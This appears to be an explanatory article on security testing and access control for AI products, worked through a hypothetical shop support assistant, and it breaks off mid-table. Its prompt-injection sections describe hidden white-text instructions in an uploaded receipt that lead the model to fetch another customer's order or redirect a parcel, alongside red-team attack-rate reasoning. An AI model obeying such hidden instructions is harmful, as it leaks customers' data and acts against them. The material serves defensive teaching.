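# Security testing of AI products before release and control of external access to them

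## The parts of an AI product and the checks made before release

Security testing of an AI product means looking for vulnerabilities before outsiders can reach them. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit. Companies that sell AI products look for these flaws by scanning code and model files and by attacking the product themselves. They also control who may use the product from outside, mainly through its API, the interface other programs use to access it.

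Much of the security testing of an AI product is the same as for any other software. In 2021 NIST, the US standards institute, set out eleven techniques as a minimum standard for developers' own testing, starting with a study of likely threats and ending with a check of the outside components included in a program. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) extended NIST's general advice on secure development to AI. Its glossary distinguishes an AI model, which is a component that computes outputs from inputs, from an AI system, which is any software or tool that works wholly or partly by using AI. A company that buys a well-tested model can still build an insecure system around it.

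### A shop's support assistant

One hypothetical AI product is a support assistant on the website of a shop that sells household goods. Customers type questions and upload files, such as photographs of damaged goods or PDF receipts. The shop's code combines the question, the text of the upload and the shop's standing instructions into a prompt, which is the text that a language model receives. The code then sends the prompt to a hosted model, which runs on an AI company's servers. A second, much smaller model, which the shop downloaded and runs itself, sorts the uploads by type.

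The assistant can also look up orders through a tool, a function that the model can request by name. The shop connects the tool using MCP (Model Context Protocol), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. The assistant is therefore a simple agent, an AI model that takes actions through software tools as well as writing text. Partner shops build the assistant into their own websites through its API.

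Six parts of this product can fail, each in its own way.

| Part | In the support assistant | A plausible flaw | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application code | The shop's own programs, which receive uploads and assemble prompts | The server stores each upload under the file name the customer chose, so a crafted name can overwrite another file | Have the server generate every file name |
| Dependencies | Outside software, such as the library that extracts text from PDFs | The installed version has a publicly known memory error | Install the corrected version |
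| Model files | The downloaded model that sorts uploads | The file format allows code to run on loading, and a stranger has altered the file | Use a format that holds only data, and check the publisher's signature |
| Model behaviour | What the hosted model writes and which tools it requests | The model obeys a sentence hidden in a customer's receipt | Restrict what the assistant can do while it handles uploads |
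| Connected tools | The order lookup | The tool returns any order whose number the model supplies | Have the tool check that the order belongs to the signed-in customer |
| Access layer | The keys, API and gateway through which programs reach the assistant and the hosted model | One partner's key opens every partner's orders | Tie each key to one partner's orders and check this on every request |

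Only some of these are bugs in the usual sense. The order lookup does exactly what its programmer wrote, but the programmer wrongly trusted the model to look up only the right orders. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework*, in the December 2025 draft of version 1.2, counts incorrect trust assumptions, bad configuration settings and outdated risk analysis as vulnerabilities.

The shop does not control all six parts. It cannot open the hosted model's files, and it did not write the PDF library. Booth and colleagues describe responsibility as shared among the model's producer, the producer of a system that uses the model, and the organisation that acquires the system. They suggest that the acquirer agree with the producers on who performs each check and how each party will attest to it.

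### The checks in order

NIST gives three reasons for working on security throughout development: to reduce the number of vulnerabilities in released software, to limit the damage from those that remain, and to remove root causes so the same flaw does not return. Problems usually cost less to fix when a team deals with them earlier. Teams overlap and repeat the steps below, but a release of the support assistant would go through them in roughly this order.

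The checks before release begin with a design review, which relies mainly on threat modelling. Reviewers start from a description of the product, its data and its users, then list possible attackers, their aims and their routes, along with design changes and things to test. For agents, OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, extends the description to every tool, data source and trust boundary, and to every channel through which outside text enters, including tool outputs. On the support assistant, this exercise would soon reveal that customers' uploads go into the same prompt as the shop's instructions. Booth and colleagues also have reviewers ask whether the model makes significant security decisions without a human in the loop.

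Static analysis examines code for flaws without running it. A scanner lists suspected flaws in the source code and their locations, and a person then sorts the real flaws from the false alarms. Two measures of a scanner's quality are precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall, the share of real flaws that the scanner reports. Suppose the shop's code contains 60 real flaws and the scanner reports 40, of which 30 are real. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 50%. The shop can work out the precision by checking the 40 reports, but it can't work out the recall because it doesn't know how many real flaws the code contains. Booth and colleagues don't distinguish between human-written and AI-generated code because they assume all code needs evaluation before use.

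Dependency scanning checks the outside software a product uses against lists of known vulnerabilities. The scanner compares an inventory of components and versions with these lists and reports any matches, often with the version that fixes each flaw. Many matches refer to a CVE record, a numbered public entry for one disclosed vulnerability. A scan would find the PDF library in the example if someone had already reported its memory error. Scanning is much less effective against a new supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust and install, because no list includes it yet. Model files can also carry such an attack. Booth and colleagues advise developers to verify where an acquired model came from, and to scan and test it for malicious content, before using it.

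Secret scanning, usually part of the same automated run, searches code and files for passwords and keys left there by mistake. It lists where it found them, and the team has to replace each secret as well as delete the line, since a copy may survive elsewhere.

Dynamic testing looks for flaws by running the product on test inputs and recording each failure with the input that caused it, so the team needs a running copy of the product. Fuzzing is a type of dynamic testing in which a program generates very many inputs, most of them malformed, to provoke failures. In the support assistant, the code that reads uploads is the natural target for fuzzing. OWASP classes document parsers as ordinary attack surface, which needs conventional tests regardless of what the model does. NIST also recommends a test for every previously reported vulnerability, so that a later change does not reintroduce it.

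Red teaming means having people or programs attack a product, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The team starts with the finished product, the threats identified in the design review, and a budget of time or attempts. It reports the attacks that worked, in enough detail for the developers to repeat them, and usually an attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. If 6 of 200 single attempts make the assistant reveal another customer's order, the rate is 3%. The rate will probably be higher if attackers can try each attack ten times and only one try has to work, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries were allowed.

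The test set-up matters as much as the calculation of the results. OWASP advises testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production, and to send attacks through the product's API so that the test includes its filters. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) points out that an attack success rate describes one session and may differ in the next. It also warns against comparing products by this rate alone, because attacks unrelated to a product's business can distort it. Testers of a bank's chatbot, for example, should use attacks about banking.

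Someone then decides whether to release the product, based on the open findings and their severity, the planned remedies, and a statement of what the team did not test. They can release it, delay it, or release a reduced version, such as an assistant that answers questions but cannot yet look up orders. OWASP treats an untested category of threat as a finding in itself and cautions against dismissing a very harmful outcome just because it is rare.

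After release, the company monitors real use through logs of prompts, outputs and tool requests, along with reports from customers and outside researchers. It uses these to raise alerts, make corrections and write new tests. Booth and colleagues advise companies to set criteria for when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version. They also call for new tests whenever a developer retrains a model or adds a data source. A company that rents its model has similar reason to test again when the provider updates it.

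### Why ordinary software checks do not cover the model

Conventional tests depend on the same input giving the same result, but a language model's output can vary. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns probabilities to the candidate tokens and picks one, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the system always picks the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable.

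In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same request even at temperature 0. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues asked a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

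The cause is a combination of rounding and server load. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracting that number gives 0, but subtracting the enormous number from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests in batches whose size varies with load, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model selects. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same explanation and notes that evaluations and regression suites (tests that developers repeat after every change) commonly rely on identical inputs producing identical outputs.

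The lab also fixed the problem by using routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the routines were slower. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, they took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. A company that rents a hosted model cannot choose which routines its provider uses. *GYROval* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to customers that even at temperature 0 "identical inputs may produce different outputs across API calls".

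When a model gets the same request repeatedly, its decision to refuse or comply can change along with its wording. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices). A second model sorted the answers into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got answers in more than one category. Even at temperature 0, the category changed for 5% to 12% of requests, although some of those changes came from the judging model rather than the model being tested.

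The figures probably do not carry over to a large commercial model, and the wavering was by far the worst on requests for copyrighted text, where what a model should refuse is debatable. Larsen's practical result carries over better. For one of the models, a single answer agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but only 90.3% at temperature 1. The number of runs a test needs therefore depends on the product's settings, and OWASP accordingly asks testers to report rates instead of a single pass or fail. Even a perfectly repeatable result holds for only one exact text, and an attacker can rephrase.

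The other difficulty is that instructions and data reach a model as the same text. In prompt injection, an outsider exploits this by putting instructions in something the model reads, and the model follows them. For example, a receipt sent to the support assistant might contain a request for another customer's order, written in white letters on a white background. The customer wouldn't see the request, but the model would read it as part of its prompt.

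Security engineers tend to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is misleading. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train it to favour their instructions or mark which passages are data, but these measures only make a successful attack less likely. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way programmers did SQL injection.

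This is also why static analysis helps little here. A scanner can find the line where a programmer pasted a customer's text into a database command, and the programmer can correct it. But the support assistant works by pasting a customer's text into a prompt, so the line that does this is not a mistake to correct.

David C therefore emphasizes safeguards outside the model and passes on the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. While the assistant reads a customer's receipt, it should be able to look up that customer's orders and nothing else. The order lookup has to enforce this limit itself. OWASP notes that a control written only into the model's instructions does not hold against injection, and recommends testing tool requests without the model, by sending crafted requests directly to the layer that should refuse them.

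### Access control and its place beside testing

Access control consists of authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorization, which determines what that caller may do. A partner shop that calls the assistant authenticates with an API key, a secret string that identifies the caller and is often all that is needed to use the API. Anyone who finds the key can therefore pose as the partner. The example's access layer fails at authorization, because the server identifies the partner correctly but then shows it everyone's orders.

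Rate limits and gateways are also common. A rate limit caps how many requests a caller may make in a given time. A gateway is a server that sits between applications and AI providers and holds the keys for those providers. With a gateway, the shop's website never contains the key to the hosted model, and the shop can log and limit all traffic to the provider in one place. But an intruder who takes over the gateway gets all the keys.

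Testing and access control each make up for some of what the other lacks. Testing can't find every flaw, and access control limits who can reach the ones it missed. Suppose fuzzing overlooked an error in the PDF library. If anyone on the internet can upload a file, anyone can trigger the error. If the shop accepts files only from signed-in customers with a recent order, and only ten an hour, far fewer people can trigger it, and the shop knows who they are. A malicious customer still could, so the shop needs testing as well.

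Access control is itself software, though, and needs the same checks as the rest of the product. Secret scanning looks for exposed keys, so it would miss a flaw that lets one partner's key open every partner's orders. Finding that flaw requires a test that signs in as one partner and requests another's order. OWASP describes an equivalent test for assistants that search a company's documents. Testers query the search index directly with different users' credentials and compare the results with what each user is allowed to see. The index fails the test if it returns a forbidden passage, even if the model then doesn't use it.

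### Five kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence show how well these checks and access controls work. Theory derives what a test or an access rule can guarantee from stated assumptions, so its conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions. In controlled experiments, researchers test a scanner, a model or a defence on cases whose right answers they know. They can therefore measure things like recall that a company cannot measure on its own product, though the cases may be unlike real ones.

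Measurements of deployed systems count things such as published vulnerabilities, exposed keys and servers open to anyone, but they miss problems that were neither reported nor visible from outside. Case reports reconstruct single failures in detail, including the check that should have caught the flaw, but don't show how often such failures happen. Surveys of practice and rules record what vendors say they do and what laws and contracts require of them.

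## What theory says tests and access controls can guarantee

### Why every scanner makes mistakes

No scanner can flag every flaw in every program without also raising false alarms. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers questions about what programs do when they run, such as whether a program ever writes outside its own memory. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can answer the question correctly for every program.

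The proof builds on a result of Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect scanner for memory errors and wanted to know whether a program P stops. They could write a new program that simulates P without causing any memory errors, then commits one after P stops. The new program commits the error only if P stops, so scanning it would show whether P stops. Since no procedure can do that for every P, the perfect scanner cannot exist.

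Real computers have finite memory, so a procedure could in principle check every state a program can be in, but there are far too many for this to be practical. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) describes even a narrower task as impossible: working out, without running a real-world program, which of its code can be reached.

The designer of a scanner therefore has to choose between more false alarms and more missed flaws. A scanner that reports every location it cannot prove safe will catch all flaws of the type it covers, but also raise many false alarms. One that reports only clear cases will raise few false alarms but miss more flaws. Most commercial scanners raise some false alarms and miss some flaws. Similarly, *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites earlier findings that static methods tend to either overestimate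 or underestimate how much code a program can reach.

### Rare flaws and false alarms

Real flaws are rare, so a scanner with a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the shop's code has 100,000 locations, 10 of which contain real flaws, and the scanner flags 80% of the real flaws and 1% of the clean locations. It then produces 8 true reports and about 1,000 false ones, and misses 2 flaws. About 8 of the 1,008 reports are correct, a precision of about 0.8%. A developer who spends ten minutes on each report will need 168 hours, more than four working weeks, to find the eight flaws.

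Better recall would hardly improve precision. A scanner that caught all ten flaws but still flagged 1% of clean locations would have a precision of 1%. For half of its reports to be real, the original scanner could flag only 8 of the 99,990 clean locations, or about one in 12,500. Precision also depends on how common flaws are in the code. If 1,000 of the 100,000 locations contained flaws, the same scanner would produce 800 true reports and 990 false ones, a precision of 45%. A vendor's precision figure from one set of programs may therefore be of little use for another.

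A second check is often easier to build than an extremely accurate first one. If the second check kept all 8 true reports and rejected 99% of the false ones, about 10 false reports would remain and precision would rise to 44%. One such check is to find an input that triggers the suspected flaw. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI can do in vulnerability research, treats this validation as a separate task from discovery. Precision can be high in practice. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 serious findings by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model.

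### What a clean test shows

A successful attack usually leaves little doubt that the flaw is real, but a test in which nothing goes wrong is harder to interpret.

Suppose testers send the support assistant n attacks and none succeeds. Let p be the true probability that an attack of this kind succeeds. If the trials are independent, the probability that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

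(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this bound is roughly 3/n, because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np) and e^(−3) is about 0.05. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty 300-trial tests would be clean.

An attacker needs only one success, so even a 1% success rate per attempt matters when the attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

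| True success rate per attempt | Clean trials needed for a 95% bound at this rate | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts | Chance of at least one success in 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | 9.6% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 0.1% | 4.9% |

Rate limits can therefore reduce the amount of testing a company needs. Suppose the shop wants to support the claim that an attacker's chance of success is below 5%. It needs about 29,000 clean trials if the attacker has 500 attempts, but only about 580 if the attacker has 10. The limit has to apply to the attacker's total attempts, across all accounts and over time. With a limit of ten uploads an hour per account, an attacker with one account can make 500 attempts in just over two days, and an attacker with 50 accounts can make them in the first hour.

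All these figures hold only if the trials are independent and drawn from the same pool of attacks that the attacker will use. Repeating one prompt 300 times at temperature 0 is closer to one trial than to 300, since the answers will be nearly the same. Testers can fix that by varying the prompts, but they cannot make an attacker choose prompts at random from the pool they tested.

Suppose an attack has 10,000 possible phrasings, of which 100 always work and the rest never do. Testers who pick phrasings at random will measure a success rate of about 1%. An attacker who also picks at random needs about 100 attempts on average to find one that works, but can then reuse it and succeed every time. An attacker who adapts will probably need fewer attempts, because they can also learn from the ones that fail. If the assistant refuses one phrasing but partly complies with another, the attacker can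 continue from the second.

The 3/n bound therefore applies to an average over the test pool and does not limit what someone can achieve by searching for the worst case. If only one phrasing in a million works, 300 random trials will miss it 99.97% of the time. Red teams can adapt their attacks too, which makes the test more realistic, but the formula then no longer gives a valid bound because their attempts are not independent.

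### Estimating what fuzzing has missed

A fuzzer can run millions of inputs and record much more than the number of failures. Marcel Böhme, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany, has worked out how to estimate from this record what remains undiscovered. His *STADS* (2018) compares a fuzzing run to an ecologist's survey. An ecologist who keeps catching unfamiliar insects can infer that many species remain unseen. In fuzzing, each input is a catch, and its species can be its path, the sequence of steps the program carries out.

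The Good-Turing estimator, which Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, gives the probability that the next input will belong to a new species:

Û(n) = f₁ / n

Here n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of paths that exactly one input has taken. This works because an input moved to the end of the run would discover a new path only if no other input had taken the same path. That is true of f₁ of the n inputs.

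Suppose the shop fuzzes its upload code with a million inputs, none of which causes a failure, and 50 paths are each taken by only one input. The estimated probability that the next input takes a new path is 50 in a million, or one in 20,000. Böhme uses the same figure as an upper bound on residual risk, which here is the probability that the next input exposes a flaw the run missed. The bound holds if triggering the flaw always counts as taking a new path, since exposing the flaw then can't be more likely than finding a new path.

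The estimate can also help a company decide when to stop testing. Böhme's roadmap, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), suggests predicting how far the residual risk would fall with a given number of extra test inputs. A certification company could then set a maximum risk for each level of certificate.

The basic estimator assumes that the fuzzer draws every input independently from the same probability distribution. Greybox fuzzers, a common type, break this assumption by design. They record which code each input reaches and make new inputs by altering the ones that reached new code, so the probabilities change during the run. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* reports that Böhme and colleagues later showed that existing methods significantly underestimate the residual risk of greybox fuzzing. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*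 proposes checking such estimators on synthetic programs for which researchers know the right answer.

The roadmap also assumes that the attacker has similar or fewer resources than the tester and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. This assumption may not hold for an attacker who reads the source code. For example, if a flaw appears only when eight particular bytes have one exact value, a fuzzer that chooses those bytes at random has a one in 2^64 chance of triggering it with each input. The flaw therefore adds almost nothing to the residual risk, but someone who finds the comparison in the code can supply the value on the first attempt.

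The estimate also covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate and failures it can detect. If the shop's fuzzer produces only PDFs and checks only for crashes, the estimate doesn't cover photographs or cases where the assistant shows a customer someone else's order.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a precisely stated property. The proof holds for every input the property covers, including any that an adaptive attacker might choose. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because it rules out a procedure that works for all programs, whereas a proof only has to work for one.

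Formal verification starts with a specification, which states the property to be proved, and a model of how the programming language or processor behaves. A person or an AI writes a proof that the program satisfies the specification under that model, and a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits language models well, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the language model can try again. The checker is small enough for people to verify.

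Until recently, cost kept formal verification out of most commercial software. The best-known example of this cost is seL4, a microkernel (the small central part of an operating system). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

AI has greatly reduced the human effort that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with a partner company, Theorem, that produced proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, so they already had fuzz tests. The team restated the expected outcome of each test as a mathematical property of the compiled program. Anthropic's model Claude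 wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq checked them.

The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes data to a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). There are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of that size, so a fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of them.

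*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. While writing them, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. This is good evidence that even widely tested code with a clean fuzzing record can contain many flaws. It also means that some proofs hold only for corrected versions of the libraries. Claude could not prove every target, and Anthropic published the specifications of some of the unproven ones.

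The proofs treat each program as a single-threaded static binary, meaning that it does one thing at a time and includes all its libraries in one file. They also assume a fixed amount of memory, a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. OpenNET lists threads, libraries loaded while a program runs, and abnormal hardware behaviour among the risks the proofs don't cover. Even if the shop's PDF library were one of the 123, the shop would probably run it on another type of processor in a program with many threads, so the proof would not apply to the program on the shop's server. The proof also would not show that the library extracts the right text, since a library can return the wrong text without crashing.

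Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore objects to the phrase "formally verified software". He prefers to name the particular properties of a program that have been verified and list what the proof assumes. He notes that seL4 and CompCert, a verified compiler, both had bugs despite extensive review. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, likewise argues that provable security has not stopped attackers from finding flaws.

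The part of a security proof that people have to trust without a automated check can be much smaller than the proof itself. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the software library behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. Reviewers can rely on the proof checker for the 6.5 million lines, but a mistake in the 26,000 could mean that a valid proof does not apply to the real program.

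Such mistakes do happen. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents helped verify xv6, a small operating system, and exposed 11 bugs in it. The project also uncovered a bug in the RISC-V processor model that its proofs relied on. The finished proofs show, for example, that the kernel does not crash, but they don't yet rule out data leaks between processes. For the support assistant, a leak between customers would probably be worse than a crash.

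A fault can also lie in software that the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib. The fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow, a type of memory error, in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that the verified program ran on.

For this reason, testing is still useful after a proof. Keel is a proof checker that runs inside the Linux kernel, and its developers proved that it accepts only valid proofs. They then fuzzed it with about 64 million altered proof files to test whether the compiled program behaved on a real machine as their model predicted (*Keel*, 2026). Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The same campaign found five listed bugs in another checker.

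### Least privilege and the confused deputy

A specification for what the support assistant says to customers is much harder to write. Keles argues that the closer software is to its users, the harder it is to define what makes it correct. But the shop can state precisely which data and functions the assistant may use.

The usual rule is least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Each program and user should have only the rights their task requires. Suppose an attacker gains complete control of an AI assistant at a shop with 40,000 customers. The attacker can reach every customer's data if the assistant can read all orders, but only one customer's data in that session if it can read only the signed-in customer's orders. This limit does not depend on how often prompt injection succeeds, but it does depend on the code that enforces it.

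Least privilege is harder to apply to a program that serves many people. The order lookup needs access to every order, because any customer might ask about theirs. Such a program can become a confused deputy, which means that someone who lacks its legitimate rights gets it to use those rights for them.

The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), based on an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler the right to write to a system directory because it kept a statistics file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote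 the records.

The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. Hardy concluded that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the customer but no way to indicate which it was using for a particular file.

Tymshare could have made the compiler reject the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and more might be added. Rejecting every file name in the directory would have blocked people who were allowed to write there. Tymshare instead added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. Some programs soon needed more than two, and the rule for opening a file grew until it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

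Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and give the holder the right to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer with no right to write to the billing file has no capability for that file to give. The compiler uses a separate capability for its statistics, so it can't mix up the two sources of authority. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later gave the first formal definition of freedom from such attacks for programming languages. They also proved that capabilities and conventional access control are fundamentally different.

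The support assistant has much the same problem as the compiler. The customer who uploads the receipt with a hidden request for someone else's order has signed in with her own password, so the website has authenticated her correctly. The model follows the hidden text and sends the other order number to the lookup tool, which recognises the shop's assistant as a legitimate caller and returns the order. A stronger password or a second login step would not prevent this, because nobody has impersonated anyone.

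The order lookup can restrict access to the customer's own orders with a token that works much like a capability. When she signs in, the shop's code can create the token and pass it to the lookup tool without showing it to the model. The model can still choose an order number, but the tool refuses any number the token does not cover. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) also recommends capabilities for AI agents and predicts that such agents will greatly increase the number of confusable deputies. Semgrep sells security tools, but its argument follows directly from Hardy's.

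Even a correct token does not stop the assistant from following instructions that someone else wrote in a file the customer uploads. Suppose the shop later lets the assistant change delivery addresses, and an honest customer uploads a receipt from a fraudulent seller. The seller has hidden an instruction in the receipt to send her next parcel to the seller's address. The token permits the request because she is signed in and is allowed to change her address. To prevent this, the shop can withhold the address tool while the assistant reads uploads, or use its own code to show the customer the new address and require her confirmation.

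## Experiments on code scanners

Recent controlled experiments on code scanners cover static analysers, fuzzers and agents built on language models.

### How a static analyser follows untrusted input

Many static analysers use taint tracking. The analyser marks data from outsiders as tainted and works out where in the program that data can go. Its rules list the sources where outside data enters, the sinks where such data can do harm, and the cleaning steps that make it safe.

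In the support assistant, the name of an uploaded file is a source, and the function that writes files to disk is a sink. The analyser parses the code to map which functions call which and how values pass between them. It then follows the file name from the upload handler through a variable and a storage path to the write function. If it finds no step that cleans the name along the way, it reports the whole route. The programmer can fix the flaw by having the server generate the name.

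The analyser misses the flaw if its rules lack the source or the sink, or if it cannot parse one of the files or trace how one function leads to another. It raises a false alarm if it does not recognise a cleaning step. *vEcho* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an alarm in Resty, a Java web framework. The analyser warned that an uploaded file's name could reach the disk, but Resty's code kept only the part after the last slash, so the name could not point to another folder.

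### How a fuzzer chooses inputs

A coverage-guided fuzzer, the main kind of greybox fuzzer, needs a harness, a small program that passes each input to the code under test. It also needs a way to detect failures, so developers usually compile that code with sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop the program as soon as it does something like read outside its own memory.

The fuzzer starts from a few valid files. It picks one, changes some bytes, runs the program on the altered file and records which branches of the code were executed. If the file reached a branch no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes. Otherwise it usually discards the file.

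Suppose the shop fuzzes its PDF library. Random bytes would almost never look like a PDF, so the library would reject them. Altered copies of a real PDF get further, and one may reach the image decoder. The fuzzer saves that copy and keeps altering it until a version declares an image larger than the memory set aside for it, and a sanitizer stops the program. The shop can fix this bug by checking the declared size.

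Fuzzing works poorly when a random change to the input is very unlikely to satisfy a condition in the code, for example because the data is compressed. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) cites a median of 324 days for fuzzers to find flaws in projects that OSS-Fuzz tests continuously.

### How an agent tests a suspicion

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent observes the current state, chooses an action, carries it out and uses the result to choose the next one. When it audits code, its actions include searching files, running a debugger and trying out test inputs.

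One agent in the CyberGym experiments received a description of a flaw in a program that reads images, which failed when a certain section of the file was too short. The agent searched the source code for the function named in the description, read how it handled that section, and found a sample image in the project's own tests. It then built a file with a short section and ran the program on it, but the program did not crash. After the agent added one byte to the file, the program crashed and a sanitizer reported a memory error.

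To confirm the result, the researchers also ran the file on the corrected version of the program. If the file crashes only the uncorrected version, the agent has found that particular flaw. A company testing new code has no corrected version to compare with, so a person still has to work out what caused a crash.

Many flaws cause no crash. For these, the agent in *vEcho* gathers evidence from the rest of the project. It checks whether the data passes through an effective cleaning step, whether users must log in before they can reach the function, and whether the installed version of a library has a published flaw.

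### Static analysers on known flaws

In 2022, Lipp and colleagues tested static analysers for C on 192 known flaws in real programs and found that the analysers missed 47% to 80% of them. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026), Tang, Zhang and Cai ran a larger and stricter test on three widely used analysers (CodeQL, Infer and Semgrep). They collected 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ code from 1,116 open-source projects, half from before a security fix and half from after one. They counted a snapshot as flagged if the analyser reported anything in the files that the fix changed.

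The researchers combined precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which runs from 0 to 1. The seven set-ups they tested scored between 0.066 and 0.478. A tool that flagged every snapshot would have scored 0.67, since its recall would be 100% and its precision 50%.

A more informative measure is how often a randomly chosen vulnerable snapshot gets more reports than a randomly chosen fixed one, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 50%, and the seven set-ups scored between 49.5% and 52.6%. Newer releases of CodeQL had more than double the F1 of the oldest, but they produced more reports on both vulnerable and fixed code.

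The test is somewhat harsh, because a fixed file may still contain other real flaws that the analyser was right to report. But the researchers also examined cases where an analyser's score on a project had dropped sharply from one year to another. In these cases, only 6 of 39 CodeQL reports and 2 of 620 Infer reports touched a line that the fix had changed. Many of the earlier successes had therefore been lucky. For example, CodeQL got a perfect score for 2019 on HAProxy, a program that distributes requests among web servers, because of reports in a different file from the one with the flaw.

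Tang and colleagues also found failures that a user would probably miss. Semgrep reported success on every run, yet in 79% of cases its logs showed that it had failed to parse some code or had run out of time. A report from such a run may be clean only because Semgrep never examined the relevant lines.

Results for different analysers are hard to compare because their developers rarely test them on the same code. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a review of 246 static security analysers, found that developers tested nearly all of them on custom benchmarks. The developers of only 11.8% of the analysers claimed to have found a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

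### Adding language models

Language models generally find more known flaws than static analysers. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) compared three of each on ten C# projects containing 63 flaws, including easy kinds such as passwords left in the code. The models had F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.80, and the static analysers 0.26 to 0.55. The models scored higher because of their higher recall, but they often gave the wrong line for a flaw, and one of them had the most false alarms of the six tools.

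Jiang and colleagues used a harder set of 120 known flaws in Java projects.

| Tool | Known flaws found | Average share of reports that were false |
|---|---|---|
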